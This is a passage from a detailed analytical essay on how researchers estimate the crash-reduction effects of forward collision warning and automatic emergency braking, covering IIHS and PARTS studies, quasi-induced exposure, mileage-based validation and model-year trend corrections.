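IIHS first announced the results in January 2016, a year before the journal published them, and many of the early numbers were smaller. *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning Systems with and without Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Cicchino, 2016) reported 23% fewer rear-end striking crashes with FCW alone and 39% fewer with FCW and AEB. Cicchino's companion paper, *Effectiveness of Volvo's City Safety low-speed autonomous emergency braking system*, reported a 41% reduction for that system. IIHS summarized the two braking results for the public as "about 40 percent."

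After the announcement, IIHS added cars from Fiat Chrysler and another year of crash data from some of the states. The estimate for FCW alone rose from 23% to 27%, and the estimate for FCW with AEB rose from 39% to 50%. The estimates for injury crashes rose more, from 6% to 20% for FCW alone and from 42% to 56% for FCW with AEB.

Fiat Chrysler's cars were included only in the analysis of FCW alone, so they cannot directly explain why the AEB figure rose by eleven points. Most of that increase probably came from the extra crash data. AEB was still a rare option, and more equipped cars came onto the road each year than the year before, so a single added year could supply a large share of all their crashes. The data may have changed in other ways too, since the published descriptions disagree on the number of states. Both 2016 abstracts give 27, while the 2016 announcement and the 2017 paper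 give 22.

The main result rests on so few crashes of equipped cars that an update moved it from 39% to 50%. Both values lie within the GM study's interval of 25% to 57%.

The extra data also reduced an oddity in the original results. In the 2016 version, cars with FCW alone had 15% fewer injury crashes of all types but only 6% fewer injury crashes in which they struck the vehicle ahead, and the 6% was not statistically significant. A system that monitors only the vehicle ahead should reduce those crashes by a larger percentage than crashes overall. Cicchino called the result surprising. It could have been due to chance or to differences between people who bought the warning and people who did not. With the added data, the reduction in rear-end injury crashes rose to 20%, which is easier to reconcile with a real effect of the warning.

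### Does braking add to warning?

If FCW alone leaves 73 of every 100 crashes and FCW with AEB leaves 50, cars with AEB have about 32% fewer crashes than cars with only the warning (50 ÷ 73 = 0.68). Braking may not explain that difference, because Honda and Fiat Chrysler supplied cars only for the warning estimate, and Acura and Subaru only for the braking estimate. If Subaru's sensors were better than Fiat Chrysler's, the same gap could appear even if braking added nothing.

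Four other studies, including Cicchino's GM study, allow the same calculation with different vehicles. *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (Cicchino, 2023) examined pickups in 25 states between 2017 and 2020. Aukema and colleagues estimated the effect of FCW alone across eight automakers in the first PARTS study. *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems* (Teoh, 2021) examined heavy trucks on limited-access highways. The last column of the table is the rate or odds ratio for AEB divided by the one for FCW alone.

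| Vehicles | FCW alone | AEB | AEB compared with FCW alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several makes, crashes of 2010–2014 (Cicchino) | 27% fewer | 50% fewer | 32% fewer |
| GM, model years 2013–2015 (Cicchino) | 17% fewer | 43% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Pickups (Cicchino) | No change found | 34% fewer | About a third fewer |
| Eight automakers, model years 2015–2020 (Aukema and colleagues) | 16% fewer | 49% fewer | 39% fewer |
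| Heavy trucks (Teoh) | 44% fewer | 41% fewer | 5% more |

The GM cars allow the fairest comparison because GM offered every model in the study both with FCW alone and with FCW and AEB. A Buick LaCrosse with only the warning can be compared with a LaCrosse of the same year that also brakes automatically. If the two GM estimates were independent, their published intervals would imply a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 50% for the 32% difference, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The gap was wider for injury crashes, which were 64% less frequent with AEB and 30% less frequent with the warning alone.

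The comparison still does not isolate the effect of AEB, because the GM cars with AEB also had longer-range radar and adaptive cruise control. Adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, which could prevent some rear-end crashes before emergency braking was needed.

In the original version of the older multi-make study, nearly all of the cars had adaptive cruise control, with or without automatic emergency braking, except some Honda Accords and most of the Volvos with City Safety. Adaptive cruise control is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between warning and braking in that study. Differences between manufacturers cannot explain the gap among GM cars. Each study largely avoids the other's weakness, and both give about 32%.

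A comparison of Honda Accords also suggests that a better sensor alone makes little difference. Most Accords had camera-based FCW, but the Touring version had radar-based FCW and adaptive cruise control. Neither warning braked the car. According to IIHS, the camera version was associated with 10% fewer insurance claims for damage to other people's vehicles and property, and the radar version with 13% fewer. These claims include many crashes that FCW could not have prevented, and both versions also had lane departure warning, so the percentages are weak evidence about rear-end crashes. But if radar and adaptive cruise control accounted for most of GM's gap, the difference between the two Accords would probably be larger.

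City Safety braked without first warning the driver, so its results help show whether automatic braking reduces crashes without a warning. The 43% reduction for Volvos with the system may partly reflect differences between makes, but it would be hard to explain if braking contributed nothing.

Pickups fit this pattern less well. AEB reduced all rear-end striking crashes and injury crashes by the same 34%, so there was no sign that it made the remaining crashes milder. FCW did not detectably change the number of crashes, yet injury crashes fell by 22% and crashes with serious or fatal injuries by 71%. Perhaps drivers braked after the warning, too late to avoid a collision but early enough to make it less severe. But AEB should reduce severity at least as well, and it did not lower the share of crashes with injuries. AEB's estimated 76% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries was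 not statistically significant, so there were probably too few such crashes to compare the two systems reliably.

AEB could plausibly have a smaller effect in pickups than in cars, because pickups are heavier and have a larger share of their rear-end crashes on fast roads. Pickups registered in the US in 2021 weighed more than 4,800 pounds on average, compared with 3,200 for cars. According to IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash rates for pickups, but few are equipped* (2022), the speed limit was at least 55 mph in 28% of the crashes in which a pickup ran into the vehicle ahead, compared with 23% for cars.

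Heavy trucks are the exception, because forward collision warning (FCW) reduced their crashes at least as much as automatic emergency braking (AEB). Teoh's data came from 62 trucking companies whose vehicles weighed at least 33,000 pounds, and covered about 2,000 crashes in more than two billion miles. Rear-end crashes fell by 44% with FCW and 41% with AEB, according to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS: Anti-Collision Tech Can Reduce Large Truck Crashes*. Crashes of all types fell by 22% with FCW and 12% with AEB, according to IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020). Professional drivers may respond to warnings more reliably than car owners do, which would leave less for automatic braking to add. Trucks this heavy also need much more road to stop. The companies that chose AEB may also have differed from those that chose only FCW.

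For cars, there is strong evidence that forward collision warning (FCW) with automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduces crashes more than FCW alone. The pattern appears within GM's models, across the makes in the 2017 study and in the much larger PARTS data, where the interval for the reduction is 13 to 20% for FCW alone and 48 to 50% for FCW with AEB. Given the truck results, the same may not be true for every vehicle and driver.

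The evidence that a warning alone prevents crashes is weaker but not negligible. PARTS found 16% fewer crashes and 19% fewer injury crashes, with narrow intervals, and the GM study found reductions of 17% and 30%, respectively. Pickups are the only vehicles in the table for which FCW showed no effect on the number of crashes, and that result depended on how Cicchino measured exposure.

### What a year of insurance leaves out

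One owner may drive 5,000 miles in a year and another 20,000 in the same model. Each contributes one insured vehicle year, although the second car has had four times as many miles in which to hit something. This does not bias the comparison if equipped and unequipped cars cover the same distance on average. If they do not, the difference in mileage becomes part of the measured effect:

measured rate ratio = rate ratio per mile × (annual miles of equipped cars ÷ annual miles of unequipped cars)

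Suppose automatic emergency braking halves crashes per mile, but people who buy it drive 20% more than other owners. Their crash rate per insured vehicle year will be 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 times that of other owners, and researchers will report a 40% reduction. If the buyers drive 20% less, the ratio will be 0.4 and the reported reduction 60%.

The formula also gives the difference in mileage that would fully account for a result. GM cars with AEB would have to be driven 43% fewer miles a year than otherwise similar cars to account for the whole reduction. That is hard to believe when the cars are the same model and year and their owners are of similar age and live in similar places. For cars with FCW alone, 17% fewer miles would be enough, which is much more plausible.

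Some of the control variables partly make up for the missing mileage. Per insured vehicle year, drivers aged 70 and over had a 67% lower rate of rear-end striking crashes than drivers under 25, probably in part because retired people drive less. Adjusting for age therefore removes some of the difference in distance driven, as well as in skill and caution. It does not account for the difference in mileage between two 45-year-olds in the same suburb if one commutes and the other works from home. Insurance researchers have since controlled for miles driven per day, in an analysis of Tesla claims that Zuby and colleagues presented.

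Some miles are also riskier than others. A driver has far more chances to hit the car ahead in an hour of stop-and-go traffic than in an hour on an empty highway, but neither insured vehicle years nor mileage readings capture this difference. The density of registered vehicles around the owner's home is only a rough substitute for a measure of traffic, because it doesn't account for where the car is driven.

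In the GM study, Cicchino left out crashes that happened outside the state where the car was insured, but still counted the insured time during out-of-state trips. If people who bought AEB travelled out of state more often than others, their crash rate would look too low.

The pickup study shows how much the choice of exposure measure can matter, because Cicchino analysed the same trucks in two ways. IIHS reports that pickups with AEB had 43% fewer rear-end striking crashes per registered vehicle year. The reduction was 34% when she instead measured exposure by how often other vehicles hit the pickups from behind. The two figures would match if pickups with and without AEB had been hit equally often per registered year. Leaving aside differences in how the two models adjust for other factors, the gap implies that equipped pickups were hit about 14% less often (0.57 ÷ 0.66 = 0.86), perhaps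 because their owners drove them less. In the 2017 study, by contrast, cars with FCW and AEB were hit from behind 20% more often per insured year than cars without them.

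## Using other crashes to measure exposure

Insurance records show how long a car was on the road, but not how far it went or how heavy the traffic was. Police reports partly make up for this by recording crashes in which a car was struck from behind. These crashes are mostly the fault of the driver behind, and they become more likely the more time a car spends among other vehicles. Researchers can therefore use the number of these crashes to estimate how much people drove the cars. They call this method "quasi-induced exposure" and call the crashes they count "control crashes". PARTS uses this method for its main estimates.

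*Quasi-induced exposure revisited* dates the method to the late 1960s. Researchers treat the "innocent victim" of a two-vehicle crash as a random draw from the traffic at that place and time. Davis, Stern and colleagues used this idea in *Estimating the Safety Effects of Automated Vehicle Technologies* to estimate how common AEB was on interstates around Minneapolis and St. Paul in 2020. About 16% of the vehicles with rear-end damage had AEB, so they estimated the same share for traffic as a whole.

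### Why the exposure cancels out

Each crash count is the amount of driving multiplied by the risk per unit of driving. Let M stand for the miles that a group of cars covers, s for its striking crashes per mile and c for its struck crashes per mile. With 1 for equipped cars and 0 for unequipped ones, the four counts are:

| | Striking crashes | Struck crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped cars | M₁ × s₁ | M₁ × c₁ |
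| Unequipped cars | M₀ × s₀ | M₀ × c₀ |

Researchers know the four counts but none of the six quantities behind them. When they divide striking crashes by struck crashes within each row, M disappears. The odds ratio compares the two results:

odds ratio = (s₁ ÷ c₁) ÷ (s₀ ÷ c₀) = (s₁ ÷ s₀) × (c₀ ÷ c₁)

The first factor, s₁ ÷ s₀, is the rate ratio researchers want. The second factor equals 1 only if other drivers hit equipped and unequipped cars from behind equally often per mile. In that case the odds ratio equals the rate ratio, and researchers don't need mileage data.

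For that to hold, the system must not change the rate of control crashes. AEB would violate this condition if its sudden braking caused more drivers to hit the car from behind. Equipped and unequipped cars must also not differ in any other way that affects c alone. A difference that affects both kinds of crash equally does not change the ratio of s to c. For example, if equipped cars spend more time in dense traffic, and this doubles their rates of both striking and struck crashes per mile, s and c both double. Adjusting for mileage alone would not correct for this difference in traffic.

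In an invented example, equipped cars have 500 striking and 1,000 struck crashes, and unequipped cars have 1,000 of each:

(500 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 1,000) = 0.5

Researchers would report a 50% reduction. But if other drivers hit the equipped cars from behind 10% more often per mile than unequipped cars, the equipped cars' 1,000 struck crashes represent only as much driving as 909 struck crashes of unequipped cars. The true rate ratio is then 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55, a 45% reduction. If other drivers hit the equipped cars 10% less often, the true reduction is 55%.

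More data would not reveal this error, just as it would not reveal confounding. But estimating exposure from crash counts adds little random error. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 43% to 56% with these counts, and would run from 44% to 55% if researchers knew the exposure exactly.

### The regression

To adjust for other factors, researchers use logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of one outcome over another. The data contain one record for each vehicle in a striking or struck crash. If p is the probability that the vehicle was the striking one, the model in simplified form is:

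log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × AEB + control variables

"AEB" is 1 for an equipped vehicle and 0 for any other. Raising e to the power b₁ gives the odds ratio. In the invented example, unequipped cars have even odds of being the striking car, so b₀ is 0. For equipped cars the odds are 1 to 2, so b₁ is log(0.5), or −0.69.

Medical researchers often have to use an odds ratio to approximate a rate ratio, which is accurate only when the disease is rare. The algebra above holds without that approximation, however common striking crashes are, because the control crashes represent driving rather than cars that avoided a crash.

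Police reports record the conditions of both kinds of crash, so the regression can compare striking and struck crashes in similar circumstances. PARTS adjusts for weather, light, speed limit, road surface, curves and intersections, as well as the driver's age and gender. To adjust a rate per mile for rain, researchers would have to know how many miles each car was driven in the rain.

The regression cannot make up for poor equipment data. Davis and colleagues used the same kind of model on the Minnesota interstates and estimated that AEB cut the rate of rear-end striking crashes by about 80%, with an interval from 70% to 88%. They reported that three earlier studies had estimated reductions between 34% and 49%. They had no automaker lists, so they inferred which vehicles had AEB from incomplete VIN decoding and a separate federal sample of investigated crashes. Their data also cover only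 one year and one type of road in one metropolitan area. Errors in identifying which vehicles had AEB may well explain much of the difference, and an estimate this far from the others should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Does automatic braking make a car more likely to be hit?

A car that brakes hard by itself could surprise the driver behind, but an early warning could lead a driver to brake sooner and more gently, giving the driver behind more time. Cicchino's 2017 study found that cars were struck from behind less often with two of the systems and more often with the third. The last column of the table shows one of her two rate ratios divided by the other, which is roughly what quasi-induced exposure would have given for the same cars.

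| System | Striking crashes per insured year | Struck crashes per insured year | Reduction implied by the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCW alone | 27% fewer | 13% fewer | 16% |
| Low-speed AEB | 43% fewer | 12% fewer | 35% |
| FCW with AEB | 50% fewer | 20% more | 58% |

The correct estimate for FCW with AEB depends on why struck crashes rose. If the owners drove 20% more, or drove in heavier traffic, the systems cut striking crashes by about 58% for the same amount of driving, and the insured-year figure of 50% is too low. If the braking caused the extra struck crashes, 50% is correct and quasi-induced exposure would exaggerate the benefit. Insured years aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

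Other vehicles hit Volvos with City Safety, the low-speed system, less often than they hit competing models. This is some evidence against the idea that automatic braking causes equipped cars to be hit more often, but not strong evidence, because it compares different makes. *Effectiveness of low speed autonomous emergency braking in real-world rear-end crashes* (2015) pooled data from several countries, used induced exposure, and found a 38% reduction, close to the 35% implied for City Safety.

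For FCW alone, the implied 16% reduction is well below the 27% reduction per insured year and matches what Aukema and colleagues later found with quasi-induced exposure. Some of the warning's apparent benefit in the 2017 study may therefore have come from owners who drove less or in lighter traffic. But the warning could also have directly reduced crashes in which the equipped vehicle was struck, in which case 16% is too low.

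### Testing the method with odometer readings

To find out whether equipped vehicles are struck more often per mile, researchers need the mileage of individual vehicles. Nine automakers supplied it for PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (June 2025). The data cover 8.6 million pickups and small SUVs from model years 2018 to 2023, or 71% of the vehicles of the selected models and years.

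Some mileage readings came from dealers, who recorded them when owners brought vehicles in for service. Others came from telematics, the data that a connected vehicle transmits to its manufacturer. Dealer readings covered 68% of the vehicles and telematics 38%, so some vehicles had both. Most vehicles had between one and 15 readings.

The analysts needed each vehicle's mileage at the end of every calendar year, but few readings fell on that date. They estimated it in one of three ways, in this order of preference:

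- If a vehicle had a reading before the end of the year and another within two years after it, they assumed steady driving in between. A vehicle with 20,000 miles on October 1 and 24,000 on April 1 would have had about 22,000 at the end of December.
- If it had only a later reading, they used the delivery date as a reading of zero miles and interpolated from there.
- If it had only an earlier reading, no more than a year old, they calculated its average daily mileage since delivery and projected it forward.

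The researchers checked these estimates on vehicles with at least three odometer readings by leaving one reading out and estimating it from the others. Interpolation was generally off by less than 500 miles, or under 5% of typical annual mileage, even with a two-year gap. Projecting forward produced larger errors and tended to overstate mileage, so if one group of vehicles needed more projections than the other, its crash rates would look too low.

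The records also did not show where people drove. PARTS counted the mileage of vehicles sold in the 16 states with crash data. If the state of sale was missing, it counted the vehicle's mileage if the vehicle had a mileage reading in one of those states. As in Cicchino's GM study, miles driven in other states therefore added to the exposure, but crashes there were not in the data.

In those states, 632,497 vehicles of the selected models and years had been in a crash, and 279,993 of them (44%) had usable mileage. Their overall rate was 2.17 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with a national figure of 3.46. PARTS suggests that the difference may come from inaccuracies in the aggregate data, or from the type and age of the vehicles and who drove them. Uncounted crashes outside the 16 states could also explain part of it. This undercount would bias the comparison only if it was larger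 for one group than for the other.

PARTS then estimated effectiveness twice for the same vehicles, once with a Poisson regression like Cicchino's, but using miles instead of insured time, and once with quasi-induced exposure. Both estimates adjusted only for model year, state, calendar year and whether the vehicle belonged to a fleet, because PARTS could not break down the mileage by driver age or weather. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

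| Crash type and system | Crashes, equipped | Crashes, unequipped | Reduction using miles | Reduction using control crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end striking, AEB | 6,104 | 5,213 | 50% (47 to 53%) | 48% (44 to 51%) |
| Road departure, LDW and LKA with or without LCA | 2,352 | 773 | 13% (−25 to 40%) | 15% (3 to 26%) |
| Rear-end struck, AEB | 25,925 | 10,502 | 6% (1 to 10%) | Not possible |

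For the two rear-end rows, the equipped vehicles covered 66.8 billion miles and the unequipped ones 23.7 billion.

### How far the test validates the method

PARTS concludes that the mileage results validate quasi-induced exposure. The two AEB estimates agree closely, but they come from the same striking crashes, so any chance error in those crashes affects both. By the odds ratio formula, the estimates can differ only if the rate of struck crashes differs between the groups. Multiplying the odds ratio of 0.52 by the struck-crash ratio of 0.94 gives 0.49, close to the 0.50 that PARTS obtained from miles. The last row of the table is therefore the real test of the method, and the agreement in the first row follows from it.

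Vehicles with AEB had 6% fewer struck crashes per mile. The interval of 1% to 10% comes from a regression on grouped data, in which PARTS added up the crashes and miles of vehicles with the same model year, state and other characteristics. When PARTS analysed each vehicle separately, the estimate was the same but the interval widened to between 14% fewer and 3% more. The model fitted the individual data poorly, and far more vehicles had no crashes than it predicted. The mileage of single vehicles was also less accurate than the totals, and the analysis treated a vehicle that appeared in several years as a new one each time. The wider interval is safer to use, and because it includes zero, there may be no difference.

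Even the wider interval excludes both the 10% increase in the invented example and the 20% increase that Cicchino found per insured year. A 20% increase would have mattered for safety as well as for the method, because the unequipped vehicles had about twice as many struck crashes as striking ones. Halving their 5,213 striking crashes would prevent about 2,600, but 20% more struck crashes would add about 2,100. The mileage data show no sign of such a trade-off, although AEB could still have caused some struck crashes if the owners of equipped vehicles also drove where such crashes are rarer.

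If the 6% reduction is real, the better estimate depends on its cause. PARTS points out that quasi-induced exposure underestimates effectiveness if AEB itself prevents struck crashes. The equipped vehicles would then have too few control crashes for the miles they covered, and 50% would be more accurate than 48%. But their owners may instead have driven in lighter traffic, with fewer vehicles behind to hit them and fewer ahead to hit. The control crashes would then correct for a difference in exposure that mileage doesn't measure, and 48% would be more accurate.

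Miles are also an imperfect standard. Elvik's 2023 synthesis of research on mileage and crashes, which PARTS cites, suggests that crash involvement does not rise in proportion to annual miles, although the Poisson regression assumes it does. Agreement between the two methods is still reassuring because their main weaknesses differ.

For AEB, the remaining uncertainty is small compared with the effect. PARTS's main estimate, from all ten vehicle segments, is a 49% reduction. If AEB's effect on struck crashes were between a 14% decrease and a 3% increase, the corrected reduction would range from 56% to 48%. This assumes that the result for small SUVs and pickups also applies to sedans and to vehicles older than model year 2018, which PARTS did not test.

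The same test provides very little evidence about lane keeping. With only 773 road departures among unequipped vehicles, the mileage estimate ranges from a 40% reduction to a 25% increase, so it is consistent with almost any plausible result. PARTS also compared struck crashes only for vehicles with and without AEB, not with and without lane systems. Yet its November 2025 injury study cites the mileage results to support using the same control crash for every system.

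Even a small error in the control matters here. Suppose quasi-induced exposure gives a 5% reduction in road departures. The true reduction is 11% if equipped vehicles have 6% fewer struck crashes per mile because of AEB, but only 2% if they have 3% more.

### Why the control fits road departures less well

Striking and struck crashes happen in much the same traffic. A driver in a queue at a traffic light can run into the car ahead or be hit by the one behind, so time spent in queues raises both risks. But as PARTS acknowledges, a larger share of road departures happen in rural areas and on roads with higher speed limits. On a country road, a car may go for miles with no vehicle behind it, and those miles add almost nothing to the count of control crashes.

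This can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that cars have 500 struck crashes and 40 road departures per billion miles in cities, and 100 struck crashes and 120 road departures per billion miles on rural roads. Suppose also that the lane system prevents no crashes. Equipped and unequipped cars each cover 10 billion miles, but the equipped cars do 62% of their driving in cities and the unequipped cars 60%.

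| | Road departures | Struck crashes | Departures per struck crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped cars | 704 | 3,480 | 0.202 |
| Unequipped cars | 720 | 3,400 | 0.212 |

The odds ratio is 0.955, so researchers would report that a system with no effect prevented 4.5% of road departures. PARTS reports an effect of about that size for LKA, yet here a difference of only two percentage points in where people drive produces it. If the equipped cars had done slightly less of their driving in cities than the unequipped cars, the same error would have hidden a real benefit.

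Adjusting for road type can remove this bias if the police report records it. In the example, equipped and unequipped cars have the same ratio of departures to struck crashes when they are compared only in cities or only on rural roads. PARTS adjusts for speed limit, curves, intersections and light, which should remove much of the bias, but its list of control variables does not include whether the road was rural or how much traffic it carried. A busy suburban highway and a deserted country road can both have a 55 mph limit. The mileage study did not adjust for speed limit, so its agreement on road departures cannot show whether the main studies adjust enough.

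Michigan data confirm that control crashes represent particular driving conditions rather than driving in general. If innocent parties were a random sample of all traffic, their mix of vehicles and drivers would be the same whatever mistake the other driver made. Zhang, Cai and Li (2023), in *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions*, tested this on 114,666 two-vehicle crashes from 2014. When the other driver had failed to stop in time, the typical error in a rear-end crash, 4% of the innocent parties were in heavy vehicles and 50% were men. When the other driver had been going too fast, the figures were 12% and 62%.

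The two groups cannot both represent the same traffic. This is not surprising, because different errors tend to happen on different roads and at different times. Zhang and colleagues had no mileage data to show which group was closer to the real traffic mix, but the result supports choosing a control crash that happens in the same conditions as the crash under study. Being hit from behind meets that requirement much better for AEB than for lane keeping.

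### Fatal crashes

When PARTS studies severe crashes, it still includes control crashes of every severity, from fatal to no-injury. It uses the control crashes only to measure how much driving took place, and minor ones do that as well as serious ones. Counting only severe struck crashes would leave far fewer to analyze, and the count would depend partly on how well each vehicle protects its occupants.

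However, minor struck crashes may be a poor measure of the driving that leads to severe crashes. Severe crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, whereas a typical rear-end collision injures nobody. If owners of equipped cars do less of their driving late at night on fast roads, they will have fewer fatal crashes for the same number of control crashes, with or without AEB. The same problem arises with rural roads, and analysts cannot fully correct for it using police reports, which seldom record travel speed.

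PARTS tried to estimate the effect of AEB on fatal crashes alone, but the model was unstable and the results were not statistically significant. PARTS attributes this mainly to the small number of deaths, and says the assumptions of quasi-induced exposure may also fail for fatal crashes. It plans to use the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, a federal database of all fatal crashes in the US, with a different measure of exposure.

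Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about that database. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that innocent drivers did not represent the driving population at certain levels of injury. One difficulty they mention is that police rarely issue citations to dead drivers, so studies that use citations to assign fault can count a driver who caused the crash as innocent. PARTS avoids that error because it uses the point of contact to separate striking from struck vehicles.

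More favourable evidence comes from *Validation of not-at-fault driver representativeness assumption for quasi-induced exposure* (2019), which compared innocent drivers in fatal crashes with drivers observed on US roads in a national survey of seat belt use. In crashes of three or more vehicles, the second and later innocent drivers closely matched the survey in gender, vehicle type, time of day and type of road, and differed little in age. Some fatal crashes can therefore provide a usable sample of traffic. But PARTS takes its control crashes only from two-vehicle collisions, so it would have to change its definition of a control crash to use these drivers.

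## Estimating the effect when nearly every new car has the system

Researchers need cars without AEB to compare with cars that have it, however they measure exposure, but few new cars still lack it. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) reports that the share with AEB rose from 4% in model year 2015 to 94% in model year 2023. To estimate AEB's effect in recent models, PARTS has to work out how those cars would have fared without it.

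### How the comparison group disappeared

The table shows how many of the 98 million cars in the PARTS build records had each system. Every car with AEB also had FCW, so the number with FCW alone is the FCW count minus the AEB count. The figures for 2023 include only cars built by the end of July.

| Model year | FCW with AEB | FCW alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4.0% | 8.8% | 87.2% |
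| 2016 | 8.7% | 6.6% | 84.7% |
| 2017 | 25.3% | 2.6% | 72.2% |
| 2018 | 39.0% | 1.9% | 59.1% |
| 2019 | 56.3% | 1.5% | 42.2% |
| 2020 | 71.4% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| 2021 | 80.0% | 0.4% | 19.6% |
| 2022 | 85.0% | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| 2023 | 94.0% | under 0.1% | 6.0% |

New cars without AEB were common in 2015 but rare by 2023. The exceptions may have been heavy pickups or basic versions sold to fleets, and their drivers may have had little in common with typical drivers of equipped cars. The comparison group has therefore become smaller and less representative.

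Cars with FCW alone became rare even sooner. In 2015 they outnumbered cars with AEB by more than two to one, but in 2023 they made up only about 5,000 of 7.1 million cars. PARTS therefore stopped estimating the effect of FCW alone. It could still study the older cars, but the result would mostly describe early systems, because about two-thirds of the 2.6 million cars with FCW alone are from 2015 and 2016. The 16% reduction that Aukema and colleagues found is still the partnership's latest estimate for FCW alone.

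### The automakers' commitment and the federal rule

AEB spread this quickly partly because of a voluntary commitment that IIHS and NHTSA brokered in 2016. Twenty automakers promised to fit AEB to at least 95% of their vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have done so. Stellantis finished last, fitting AEB to every vehicle in the heavier class that it built in the year to August 2026. Ford, GM, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan finished earlier, and the other 15 companies sell no vehicles in that class in the US.

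The commitment set a low standard for performance. The warning had to meet some of NHTSA's timing requirements. Automatic braking had to cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. Many current systems do much better, according to IIHS. The share of cars with AEB can therefore stay level while the systems improve.

The federal rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, is stricter. It will require FCW, AEB and automatic braking for pedestrians on all new light vehicles (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). Cars will have to avoid hitting another vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

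Large automakers must comply by September 2029 and small manufacturers by 2030. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving those deadlines to September 2031 and 2032, respectively. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that in early tests of model year 2025 cars, AEB did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal is published, and the current deadlines stand unless NHTSA adopts it. A court challenge to the rule is on hold in the meantime, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

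A delay would give automakers longer to meet the stricter performance requirements, but it would not restore the comparison group, because almost every new car already has AEB.

### Why newer cars can make AEB look better

Newer cars tend to have fewer crashes whether or not they have AEB. They may have better brakes and less worn tyres, and different people may drive them. Quasi-induced exposure cancels out such differences only if they reduce striking and struck crashes by the same proportion. But better brakes help a driver avoid the car ahead without stopping the driver behind from hitting their car, so the ratio of striking to struck crashes can fall from one model year to the next even if AEB has no effect.

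In an invented example, unequipped 2016 cars have 80 striking crashes for every 100 struck crashes. General improvements would lower that to 72 for unequipped 2022 cars, and AEB halves the 72 to 36. If every 2022 car has AEB, researchers can't observe the 72. If they compare the 36 with the 80 from 2016 instead, they will report that AEB reduces striking crashes by 55% rather than 50%.

Adding model year to the logistic regression solves this problem only while each year has enough cars with and without AEB. Analysts can then estimate the effect of AEB by comparing equipped and unequipped cars of the same year, and the effect of model year from the change among unequipped cars. Once every new car has AEB, analysts can't separate the two effects, because a large effect of AEB with no general improvement would fit the crash counts as well as a smaller effect with some general improvement.

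### Subtracting the model-year trend

PARTS deals with this by measuring the general improvement in older cars and assuming that it continued. PARTS describes the method as similar to one Farmer used in 2004 and 2006 to study electronic stability control (which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid) after it had become standard on most cars.

The analysts first run a regression on only the cars without AEB from model years 2015 to 2019. There were enough of these cars because about half of the crash-involved cars from 2019 still had no AEB. The regression slope is the yearly change in the log odds that a car in the data was the striking one rather than the struck one. AEB cannot have caused this change, because none of these cars had it.

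In a second regression, the analysts estimate a separate coefficient for each combination of model year and equipment, measured against unequipped 2019 cars. For model years 2015 to 2019, the effect of AEB is the coefficient for equipped cars minus the one for unequipped cars of the same year. From 2020 on, PARTS includes only equipped cars and corrects their coefficients:

corrected coefficient = coefficient for equipped cars − slope × (model year − 2019)

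Suppose the coefficient for equipped 2022 cars is −0.80 and the slope is −0.02 a year (both invented). Three years of general improvement account for −0.06, so the corrected coefficient is −0.74:

without the correction: 1 − e^(−0.80) = 55.1%

with the correction: 1 − e^(−0.74) = 52.3%

PARTS drops unequipped cars from 2020 onward to avoid correcting twice for the general improvement. If they stayed in, the regression would remove part of that improvement, and subtracting the slope would remove the same part again. PARTS gets an overall figure by averaging the results for the model years, giving more weight to years with more equipped cars among the control crashes.

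### Whether the trend continued

The correction assumes that the general improvement continued at the same rate after 2019. PARTS acknowledges that its estimates for newer cars could be inaccurate if it did not. In the invented example, if the improvement had stopped in 2019, no correction would be needed and the true reduction would be 55.1%. If it had doubled to −0.04 a year, the true reduction would be 49.3%.

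The error also grows with every model year. If the slope is wrong by 0.01, the coefficient is wrong by 0.01 for 2020 and 0.04 for 2023, and would be wrong by 0.10 for 2029. More crash data from new cars would not reduce this error, because the same mistaken slope would apply to all of them.

The slope could also be wrong for the years PARTS measured. Cars without AEB made up 96% of the 2015 model year but only 44% of 2019. If careful drivers switched to equipped cars sooner, the remaining buyers of unequipped cars would have been riskier each year. This would have hidden some of the general improvement, making the slope too shallow and AEB in newer cars look more effective than it is. If the remaining buyers were instead more careful each year, the error would go the other way. PARTS adjusts for driver age and gender, vehicle class and fleet sales, but not for car model or how cautiously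 people drive.

PARTS also compares every later model year with unequipped 2019 cars. If the drivers of those 2019 cars were unusually likely to hit the car ahead, AEB would look more effective than it is in all the later model years, even if the slope was right.

The slope reflects the age of the cars as well as their design. In any year, a 2019 model is four years younger than a 2015 model, so its tyres have had less time to wear and it is more likely to still have its first owner. Cars from 2021 to 2023 were at most about three years old when they crashed. If the effect of age differs from one year of a car's life to the next, a straight line fitted to older cars will not describe these newer ones well.

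PARTS could test part of the assumption by checking whether the crashes of cars without AEB from model years 2020 to 2023 follow the extended line. Its build records already include about 7.1 million of these cars, but neither of the 2025 reports includes this check. The result would not be conclusive, because these cars are increasingly unusual. Still, a clear departure from the line in model year 2020, when 29% of cars had no AEB, would be a reason to doubt the assumption.

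### Has AEB become more effective?

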